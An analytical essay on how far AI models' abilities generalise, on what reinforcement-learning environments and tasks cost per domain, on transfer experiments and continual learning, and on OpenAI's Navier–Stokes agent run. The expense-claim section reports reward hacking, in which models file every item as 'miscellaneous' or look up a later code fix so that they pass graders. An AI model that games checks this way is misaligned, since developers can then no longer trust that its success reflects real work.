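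Zhu asked whether tests of economically useful work measure something that academic tests miss. Four of the 12 benchmarks tested such work, including professional tasks, work in a computer terminal and conversations with customers. These four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in scores on the four economic benchmarks, and a three-factor model accounted for 81 per cent. The three-factor model's advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

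So a model that is good at exams is usually good at these work tasks too. This is evidence against the idea that companies are only teaching their models to pass exams, but the economic benchmarks are also public, so developers can train for them. The remaining 11 benchmarks included the other economic ones, so Zhu did not test whether academic scores alone could predict success on the work tasks.

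General factors also appear in less obvious places. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six domains of creativity and found that one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. Neither figure is adjusted for release date.

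Haznitrama and colleagues also came close to the unusual benchmark that Epoch AI wanted by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. The model has to complete a grid of patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks. Developers had much less reason to train for card sorting than for coding, so this is some of the better evidence that general ability extends beyond what companies pay for.

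The pattern grids were an exception when the models saw them as pictures, because scores then had a correlation of only 0.09 with general ability. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this does not show that the two are unrelated. But the models did worse with pictures than with text on all three tests, while people found the grids easier as pictures. A model's general ability may therefore predict its performance on an unfamiliar task well when the task is in text, but poorly when the same task depends on seeing.

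## What does it cost to make a model good at one domain?

Companies that can afford to pay for practice in every domain can raise every score at once. Most of this spending is on reinforcement learning, for which tasks are scarce. People had already put the text for pretraining on the internet for other reasons, but Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, points out that there is no similar supply of tasks. Each task needs an environment to act in, tools, a stated goal and a grader, and the company must be able to reset everything so the model can try again from the same point.

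Software comes closest to having ready-made training tasks, because programmers keep old versions of their code, describe the bugs they fix and write tests. Even so, most of these records are unusable. SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects and ended up with 2,294 working tasks. OpenAI then paid 93 programmers to check 1,699 of those, and they flagged more than two thirds for removal. Few other fields keep records nearly as good, so companies have to create the tasks themselves.

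### Teaching a model to file expenses

Suppose an AI company wants its model to handle expense claims. One founder told Barber and Denain that the leading companies favour work that is valuable and easy to quantify. Handling expense claims meets both criteria because every large firm processes them and each claim either follows the firm's policy or breaks it.

Engineers first build a working copy of the expense software and invent a company to go with it, including employees, receipts, emails and a travel policy. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the training-data company Mercor, describes how this works for law. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the messages and files that would go with it, and AI models help fill them in. The software copy also has to work properly,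 and a researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers get an AI to throw together a buggy website, which is useless for training.

One copy can support hundreds of tasks, which accountants would write in this case. An easy task might be to file a taxi receipt. A harder one might be to file a claim for a four-day trip with expenses in two currencies, a missing receipt, and a hotel bill that includes a minibar charge the policy excludes.

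The grader is a program that checks the submitted claim's total and categories, and whether the model left out the minibar and asked for the missing receipt. A slide deck or a legal memo has no single right answer, so an expert writes a list of criteria and another AI model applies it. Foody says the model being trained cannot write this list itself, because it might be wrong about half of its own mistakes.

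The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Training compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 73 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1 per cent, that falls to 6 per cent, so the company would waste nearly all the compute it used on the harder task. Giving partial credit helps. When Surge AI, another supplier, rewarded a model for each criterion it met in a set of office tasks, the share of training tasks that produced any reward rose from 16.8 to 82.7 per cent.

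The company then runs, say, 64 attempts at the four-day claim, each in its own copy of the software. If 4 succeed and the grader gives them one point each, the average score is 0.06. In a simple version of the method, training makes the model much more likely to repeat the choices in the successful attempts, because those attempts scored 0.94 above average. It makes the model slightly less likely to repeat the choices in the failed attempts, which scored only 0.06 below average.

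Some of the successes may be cheats. If the grader checks only the total, for example, the model may learn to put every item under "miscellaneous". Models in coding environments have looked up the correct fix in a later version of the same project. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered such cheating their most important quality problem, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Somebody has to read the attempts, close the loophole and run the task again.

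Once the model succeeds at a task about 70 per cent of the time, the company may also drop that task and look for a harder one. But it can reuse the software copy for later models, as SemiAnalysis notes. Returning to a domain should therefore cost less than entering it, though it still costs something each time.

### A real training run

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a run of this kind in unusual detail. Mercor trained an open model with 397 billion weights on 1,928 tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. The model made 16 attempts each time it was given a task. On 480 other tasks from the same three fields, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. That is a big improvement for fewer than 2,000 training tasks, but the trained model still failed nearly three quarters of the time.

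Much of the work was fixing faulty software. One tool for editing presentations returned nothing even when it had worked, and a tool for reading PDFs scrambled multi-column tables. Fixing faults like these raised a smaller model's average score from 22.74 to 28.69 per cent before any training, roughly as much as one pass through the training tasks would have. So a model can look weak in a domain partly because of faults in the software around it.

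Mercor concludes that the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because training as a whole added 10 to 12 points and the best single change to the algorithm added 3.9. Mercor sells data, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The gain of 10 to 12 points also depended on the algorithm and the compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the data contributed.

### What the parts cost

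Barber and Denain collected these prices in early 2026, apart from the first, which comes from SemiAnalysis.

| Purchase | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One exceptionally complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Exclusive use of tasks or environments | 4 to 5 times the shared price |

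Foody gives a wider range for tasks, from $50 to $10,000. He says the most natural way to price them is to start with what a better model is worth to the customer and estimate how many tasks it would take to get there, but Mercor also looks at its own costs. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before the supplier adds its margin.

Running the attempts can cost more than buying the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost for tasks on which each attempt takes 500,000 tokens. They assumed 64 attempts and a price of $15 per million tokens, which was what customers then paid for output from Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. One training run would therefore cost

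500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

per task. A company that used the task five times, in research and in production, would spend $2,400.

The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. Attempts at the hardest tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, which would make the cost $96 a run. Erdil and colleagues also used the customer price of compute, because a company cannot sell compute while using it for training, but the chips cost less than that to run. Foody says a Mercor run with 1,800 tasks used about $500,000 of compute, or roughly $280 a task.

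Erdil and colleagues conclude that companies should pay for good tasks, because poor ones waste the compute. If the compute costs $2,400, replacing a $100 task with a $1,100 one raises the total by 40 per cent, which is worthwhile if the model learns over 40 per cent more. All three work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments, so they have an interest in higher prices. Their reasoning is sound if the compute estimate is about right, but much weaker if the compute costs $96 a run.

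### The price of a domain

Suppose a company decides that 20,000 tasks will make its model good at accounting. This is a realistic number, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model, according to SemiAnalysis. If each task costs $1,000, plus $2,400 for compute, the company would spend $20 million on tasks and $48 million on compute, for a total of $68 million.

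$68 million is a lot to spend on accounting practice but very little for a leading AI company. It is about 0.4 per cent of the $19 billion that one projection gave for OpenAI's research compute in 2026, and 1.7 per cent of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on all its compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is $68 million about every 15 hours.

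The sum leaves out many costs. Copies of 20 complex products could add $6 million, and exclusive rights could raise the price of the tasks from $20 million to as much as $100 million. The sum also omits the salaries of the company's own staff, the tasks they reject, the pretraining of a model good enough to succeed occasionally, and anything the company can learn only from real customers. If each attempt needed a $500 laboratory experiment, 64 attempts at a single task would cost $32,000.

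The biggest uncertainty is whether 20,000 tasks would be enough. Mercor's model improved by 11 percentage points after training on about a tenth as many, but that result doesn't show whether training on 20,000 would make it reliable. Later gains may need harder tasks, which take experts longer to write.

*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. At $68 million per occupation, making a model good at all of them would cost about $54 billion. That is more than the $50 billion that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend on all its compute in 2026, as reported by Epoch AI. The real figure would be lower because occupations share tasks, such as filing expenses, which is part of nearly all of them. How much lower depends on how much training in one occupation improves a model's work in others.

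### A fast-growing market with poor quality control

Suppliers have grown quickly on this demand. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Citing the same documents, 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work.

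Foody says that some leading AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, enough for two or three domains of the size in the illustration. He also mentions a price of $2,000 per legal task. The two figures cannot both be typical, because a customer buying 50,000 tasks at that price would pay $100 million a month, and Mercor's entire revenue in June was about $167 million. Either the average task is much cheaper or very few customers buy that many.

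Chinese companies buy from American suppliers too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays an estimate, which Forbes got second-hand through two entrepreneurs, that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers. That figure covers all kinds of data work. Chinese suppliers are also growing. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that a recording of someone doing a complete piece of office work can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500), which is within the range that Barber and Denain found for tasks.

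Many buyers of training data are unhappy with what they get. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the final price was 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. The first 5 per cent of the work was careful and the rest was padding. Some suppliers sell data drawn from the same source as a benchmark, to raise a model's score before a launch. Buyers have started to test each supplier's data by training with and without it, and they blacklist suppliers whose data makes no difference.

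Lambert hears similar complaints from American researchers, but thinks better environments are an easy improvement that companies haven't made yet. If that's right, the cost of training a model in a domain could fall a lot without any change in how models learn. A company that now throws away half its tasks could get the same training for about half the money if all of them were usable.

### Is practice just cheap?

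Patel infers from AI companies' purchases of office tasks that they do not expect their models to generalise well. The prices weaken this inference. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year from accounting customers and its model would learn most of accounting from general training anyway. If $68 million of practice raised that revenue by 7 per cent, it would pay for itself within a year, ignoring the cost of serving new customers. A company that expected its model to generalise well would therefore still buy it.

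Total spending can be substantial. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year. They note that this is small compared with the compute budgets of leading companies, but much of the compute goes to running the tasks. In the illustration, each dollar spent on tasks requires another $2.40 of compute. At that ratio, $1 billion of tasks would cost $3.4 billion in total, including the compute to run them.

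Even that would not show that models fail to generalise, because a company might buy a wide variety of tasks to teach general skills, as Amodei says Anthropic does. Better evidence of generalisation would be a fall in the number of tasks needed for each new domain, for example from 20,000 for accounting to 5,000 to reach the same standard in insurance. AI companies could check this in their own records, but they don't publish such figures. Surge AI reports that a model trained on office tasks that included no programming also got better at programming, though controlled experiments are needed to tell how common this is.

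### Firms that buy their own training

A bank or an insurer could also pay to have a model trained on its own work. *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)* predicts that this business will win, partly because private data is hard to copy. A rival can learn an algorithm from a leak, but would have to repeat years of trial and error to build the same set of tasks. In a comment, the author gives the example of internal paperwork, where a general model may succeed 90 per cent of the time and a little training might raise that to 99 per cent.

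Foody makes a similar pitch to large companies. A model has to know how people generally do a job and how the particular firm does it, and he thinks a firm can teach an open model both. In Mercor's run with 1,800 tasks and $500,000 of compute, a model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent.

As with other specialised models, whether this pays depends mostly on volume. Suppose a firm buys 1,800 simple tasks at $200 each and spends the same $500,000 on compute, or $860,000 in total. If it processes 100,000 expense claims a year and each failure costs $20 to fix, raising the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent saves $180,000 a year. The firm would need almost five years to recover the money, and a new general model would probably have overtaken the specialised one by then. A firm with a million claims a year would recover it in about six months.

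Commenters on the forum post object that a general model trained on the same tasks would match the firm's own model at its speciality and beat it at everything else. One commenter imagines a tap that gives people electric shocks, and argues that neither a plumbing robot nor an electrician robot, trained separately, could solve the problem because it involves both trades.

The objection holds only if the AI company can get the data. A bank that keeps its records private may have to train its own model, but one whose work resembles other banks' work can wait for an AI company to buy similar tasks and spread the cost over its customers. SemiAnalysis expects the large AI companies to eventually take most of the revenue from custom training. In January 2026, though, start-ups were winning customers by charging about a fifth of OpenAI's price, often at a loss.

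So far, the makers of general models are by far the biggest buyers of practice material. They provided about 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor reportedly expects to earn more from AI start-ups and large companies than from the model makers by 2028, but it gave that forecast to investors who were worried about its dependence on a few customers.

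## Does training in one domain improve others?

A company that has bought 20,000 accounting tasks may need far fewer for insurance, or it may need another 20,000. The direct way to find out is to train a model in one subject and measure how its performance in others changes. Test scores that rise together across subjects cannot show which is true.

### How a transfer experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether training a model in mathematics makes it better at law. They test the model on both subjects, train one copy on mathematics alone, and test that copy again. If its law score rises from 40 to 46 per cent while a copy with no further training stays at 40, the transfer is 6 percentage points. For comparison, they can train a third copy on law for the same length of time. If that copy reaches 70 per cent, the mathematics training raised the law score a fifth as much as the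 law training did.

The law questions must not appear in the training data, which is hard to guarantee. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 tasks in six domains, from public sets that often shared the same sources. They deleted every question whose text sat entirely inside another question, which removed 27 per cent of the mathematics problems. This check misses reworded problems, and it can't reveal what was in a model's pretraining data.

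Learning the answer format can also raise scores. A model fresh from pretraining may give the right answer but put it where the grader doesn't check. Almost any reinforcement learning fixes this, so scores rise in every domain for a reason that has little to do with the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues continued each training run until its scores levelled off, which makes the comparison between training domains fairer, but better formatting can still inflate the improvement over the original model.

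### Practising only mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems only. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The other learned by imitating correct solutions that a larger model had written. They then gave both copies four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and healthcare), and four of skills such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

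| Average score | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

This table has 51.0 where the paper prints 60.0, because the paper's four individual scores average 51.0. Most of the gain in other reasoning comes from the planning test, where the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The copy trained by imitation reached 68.6 on the same test, so the untrained model's low score was probably due to trouble with the format. Without that test, the average gain from reinforcement learning is 9.5 points, compared with 26 in mathematics. That is still substantial transfer, and it includes a gain of 11 points in coding.

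Reinforcement learning probably did less damage than imitation because it makes some of the model's own attempts more likely, whereas imitation trains the model to write like another model. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly shifted the probabilities of logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation also shifted many words irrelevant to the task. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar difference within mathematics. Training a small model to produce counterexamples also raised its scores on four standard mathematics benchmarks, and this transfer came from the reinforcement stage, not the imitation stage before it.

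Later work makes the result look less general. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3, which has 12 billion weights, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other declined. The earlier result therefore depended partly on the choice of Qwen. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from better formatting, which may explain some of the difference. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) had also found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often reduced coding scores, in contrast to the 11-point gain above.

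Mathematics may still be an unusually good domain to train on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes models trained separately in four domains and calculates a statistical bound on how accurate each would be in the other three. Nine of the 12 combinations beat the original model. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, by as much as 25.9 points, while training on SQL, a database query language, lowered the result in mathematics by 4 points. A company could exploit such differences with a training schedule like the one proposed in *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), which favours domains where training also helps the others.

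### Knowledge and habits of reasoning

Training in one domain can help a model use knowledge it already has about another, but training on algebra does not teach it pharmacology. In the Qwen experiment, training on mathematics raised scores by only 2.6 points on healthcare questions, compared with 15 points on graduate-level science questions, where working through a problem probably matters more.

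Experiments with Guru suggest that training in one domain improves some others but not all. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on 3,000 tasks from one domain at a time. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose even when the training came from other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables hardly improved unless the models trained on that kind of task. They think pretraining had covered mathematics, coding and science so heavily that practice in almost any domain could draw out the knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the pretraining.

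A Zebra puzzle gives a list of clues and asks, for example, who lives in which house. Three models with 7 billion weights, trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1 per cent or less on these puzzles. A model trained from the same base on the full Guru dataset, which includes Zebra puzzles, scored 39 per cent. The near-zero scores may partly reflect formatting, but they are hard to reconcile with strong general reasoning.

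Training in other domains also helped much less with competition problems than with school-level mathematics and short programs. Training on harder problems could even hurt performance in another domain. A model trained only on the harder mathematics problems scored 21.7 instead of 15.8 on a mathematics competition, but 73.1 instead of 82.3 on simple programming tasks.

Training on all six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone. This result suits a company that wants to put many purchases into one model, but it doesn't make any of them unnecessary, because the mixture contained the same 3,000 tasks from each domain.

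Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for why the same training can help in one domain and hurt in another. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their mathematical model, if training continues indefinitely, it keeps only the strategies with the most support from related training problems, in their original proportions, and creates no new ones.

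Suppose a model would try algebra on a new scheduling problem 40 per cent of the time, exhaustive search 10 per cent and a rule of thumb 50 per cent. Training on mathematics then doubles its use of algebra and search, to 80 and 20 per cent, and it stops using the rule of thumb. If only search solves the problem, and the model carries it out correctly, its success rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, but if only the rule of thumb works, it falls from 50 per cent to zero.

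The pattern is less absolute in real training, where about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new or just rare. Either way, this account predicts that improvement will transfer between domains that reward similar strategies, but will not be general.

### Agents in unfamiliar settings

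In one study, training an agent in one setting helped much less in others, even though the skills agents need, such as planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes, seem general. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers five text-based settings: an online shop, a search engine, a household, a grid world and a crafting game. A 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41 points in the setting where it was trained, but only 3.4 points in the others. Training transferred better within a setting, where training on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

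The average effect is small, but some individual effects were large, in both directions. An agent that practised with the search engine scored 47 in the shop, up from 29, because it had learned to write focused queries and pick out the relevant information. An agent trained in the grid world scored only 10 in the shop. The grid world listed the available actions at every step, and the agent seems to have come to depend on the list.

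The ability to recover from failure did not transfer reliably. In one example, after a search failed, an agent trained on search tried a more specific query and eventually found the answer, while an agent trained on household tasks kept sending almost identical queries.

Researchers at Meta got worse results with a Llama model of similar size (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*). Training on household tasks cut the model's shopping score from 34.4 to 15.2, whereas in Xi and colleagues' study it raised the score from 28.6 to 34.3. Some of the drop may be ordinary forgetting, since the Llama model had just been trained briefly on shopping tasks. But training on shopping tasks also cut its household score from 25.8 to 10.8, even though it had no recent household training to forget.

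Liu and colleagues also found that realism mattered less than they expected. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved the agent's other abilities better than training in the realistic household did. They suspected that an agent benefits from having to plan further ahead and sort through more information. To test whether extra information helps, they added irrelevant details to the training settings, such as a monitor in the house showing a shopping page. Sokoban practice lowered the agent's score in the shop from 34.4 to 15.0, but only to 24.8 when the practice included such details.

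A single model can at least keep several of these skills. When Xi and colleagues trained a shopping agent in the crafting game, its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. It scored 82.5 in the game, compared with 80.9 for an agent trained only on the game. The earlier shopping training therefore added little to its final performance in the game, though the agent may have learned the game faster.

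The models in all these experiments are much smaller than the ones AI companies sell. In the Guru experiments, transfer looked much the same at 32 billion weights as at 7 billion, which suggests that size alone may not improve transfer. Only the leading companies can run the same test on their largest models.

### Patel's objection and Amodei's answer

In his February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Patel raised the objection, which he loosely attributed to Rich Sutton, that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and computing, and specially built environments, to learn Excel or a web browser. If companies have to build in these skills, they may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei answered by comparing reinforcement learning to pretraining, which generalised more as its text became more varied. Companies began reinforcement learning with mathematics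 contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks, so he expects it to generalise more too.

He admitted it is a puzzle that models train on trillions of words while people need far fewer. His tentative explanation is that training partly does what evolution did for people, since a model, unlike a brain, starts from random weights. Patel asked why companies pay to teach a model to use Slack if the finished model can learn as it works. Task prices show that they might do so simply because this training costs little compared with what it earns.

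Amodei's prediction about variety is easier to test. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task. It measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and found that the reducible error, the part that more data can remove, shrinks in proportion to *D*^(−α), where *D* is the amount of one kind of data. In mathematics and coding with an 8-billion-weight model, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the environments would therefore remove about 25 per cent of the reducible error, doubling the tasks 16 per cent, and doubling the attempts 7 per cent.

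The environments also had to differ in substance. He et al. trained a coding agent in 64 environments, either all based on one software project or spread over eight. With the same compute, its success rate on projects it had never seen was 18.0 per cent after training on one project and 26.1 per cent after training on eight.

Other experiments had similar results. *RLVE* (2025) found that adding environments steadily improved results on 50 environments that the models had never trained in, and that more data from the original environments was not enough. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), 20,000 artificial coding problems of four kinds improved mathematics scores more than 25,000 real contest problems did. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that results on unfamiliar tool-use tasks improved as the number of environments grew, but with diminishing returns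 between 50 and 85.

Amodei is therefore right that variety produces generalisation, at least to similar work. An agent that can repair an unfamiliar software project is still some way from running a clinical trial. The comparison with pretraining also has a practical weakness, because there is no ready-made source of training environments as the web is for text.

Amodei also claimed that training on verifiable tasks already generalises to tasks that are hard to verify. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found mostly the reverse. Models improved at mathematics and coding almost as much from practising on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring their answers, as from practising mathematics with an automatic checker. But with the automatic checker, progress on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the models practised on, so those tasks needed the second model. These models answered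 in a single turn without reasoning at length, so Anthropic may well see different results in its own models.

### Abilities without direct training

AI companies sometimes find that a model can do something they did not train it to do. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and AJ (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o3, which could work out where a photograph was taken even though it had not been explicitly trained to do so. The model had learned to use tools, zoom in on images and reason about what it saw, and it combined these skills to locate the photograph. Patel and AJ still expected companies to train models in hundreds of specialised domains.

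A more important case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose language model that is strikingly capable at computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed in its own tests that the model was a step up from earlier ones, which had already been improving quickly at security tasks.

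In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge takes Anthropic's presentation to imply that this ability came from a research breakthrough or a larger pretraining run. He suspects that the main cause was heavy reinforcement learning aimed at security. This is a guess, and testing it would require records of the tasks the model was trained on.

If Millidge is right, the security ability is a clear example of domain-by-domain spending. If it came from general training instead, that would support the general-system view, but less than it might seem, because security work overlaps heavily with programming. A model that can work out why a program fails already has much of what it needs to find the program's weaknesses. A similar jump in a field far from software, such as negotiation, would be much stronger evidence.

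### Learning on the job

Companies would have less reason to pay for training in advance if a model could learn each job after starting it. Patel gave Amodei the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. When he asks a language model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't help it improve in a way that lasts.

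Amodei thought that models might not need this ability. They know far more than any new employee, and they can take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He also said that unfamiliarity with a company's code is not among the main complaints he sees about coding agents. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the code serves as a memory that other work lacks. Amodei took this to mean that a model can learn just by reading the code what a new programmer might need six months to learn.

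Amodei also thought continual learning had a good chance of being solved within a year or two. One route he suggested was to let models read more at once, which he called an engineering problem. Patel pointed out that this limit had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but had changed much less since. He added that people report worse results when models have to use very long texts.

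Ten months later, researchers are actively working on continual learning but haven't solved it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites recent work on two approaches. In one, the model's weights change as it works, which risks overwriting older abilities. The small losses in the shopping and crafting experiment suggest that reinforcement learning can keep this risk fairly low, but that agent learned from thousands of scored attempts, which an employee doesn't get in the first month.

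In the other approach, the weights stay fixed and the agent keeps written notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that an agent can learn this way from the feedback it receives in ordinary use alone. Notes can cause trouble if they all share one memory. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule that an agent wrote while fixing one kind of bug can then turn up in its instructions for a different kind. To avoid this, the agent needs separate notes for each family of tasks and has to recognise which family a new task belongs to.

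Researchers can also train a model to be better at learning. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on sequences of four related tasks, where it could get more reward by using what it had learned from earlier tasks. Its scores rose towards the end of each sequence. The model also improved somewhat in settings it had not trained in, which suggests that learning from experience may be a transferable skill. The results are preliminary, and the longest test sequences had eight tasks.

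If this skill transfers widely, companies could pay once to develop it and save much of what they now spend on practice in each domain. The savings would depend on how many experiences the model needed. If an agent could learn a firm's expense policy from ten corrected claims, most of the 20,000 practice tasks would be unnecessary. If it needed 10,000 corrections, the practice would only move from the AI company to its customers, who would have to put up with the agent's mistakes.

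## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show?

AI companies rarely disclose how much they spend on a single domain. Mathematics is the best-documented exception, because in September 2026 OpenAI published how many agents, hours and tokens it had used on one famous problem. Outsiders have counted and priced many of the results that followed.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its density set to 1, they are

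∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0.

Here **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion, and **f** is any external force. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

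According to the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a fluid's speed can grow without limit. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches long and thin as it speeds up. Such a flow is hard to find because, with the force **f** alone on one side of the equation, the terms on the other side must become enormous near the vortex and still cancel so precisely that **f** is smooth.

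OpenAI started work on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents ran a new internal model, which OpenAI had been training since August 28, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that the flows can break down.

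The breakthrough came on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on them for about 50 hours and found a flow that breaks down without any outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents there from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

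The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI already sold to the public, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking on the problem after learning of his work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge on a related problem, and that OpenAI denied any wrongdoing.

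### What the run cost

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion on the whole effort, which included Euler and the other problems. They sent each other 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, out of 4.9 million in total.

OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the software developer Willison (2026) calculated that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million. The true cost could be higher, because the internal model may be more expensive to run and the calculation leaves out the text the agents read. It could also be lower, because OpenAI does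 not pay retail prices. A reader commenting on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimated that the work in Lean cost another $1 million or $2 million, but this is the weakest of the estimates.

Few mathematicians could spend $15 million on a week's work, but that is less than a thousandth of the $19 billion that one projection gave for OpenAI's research compute in 2026, and less than a quarter of what 20,000 accounting tasks would cost in the earlier illustration. Training on those tasks would change the model's weights and make it better at later accounting work, whereas the money for Navier–Stokes paid for inference compute, which produced a theorem but did not change the weights. Later agents can still build on the theorem, as the Navier–Stokes agents did with the Euler result.

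### Hundreds of cheaper results

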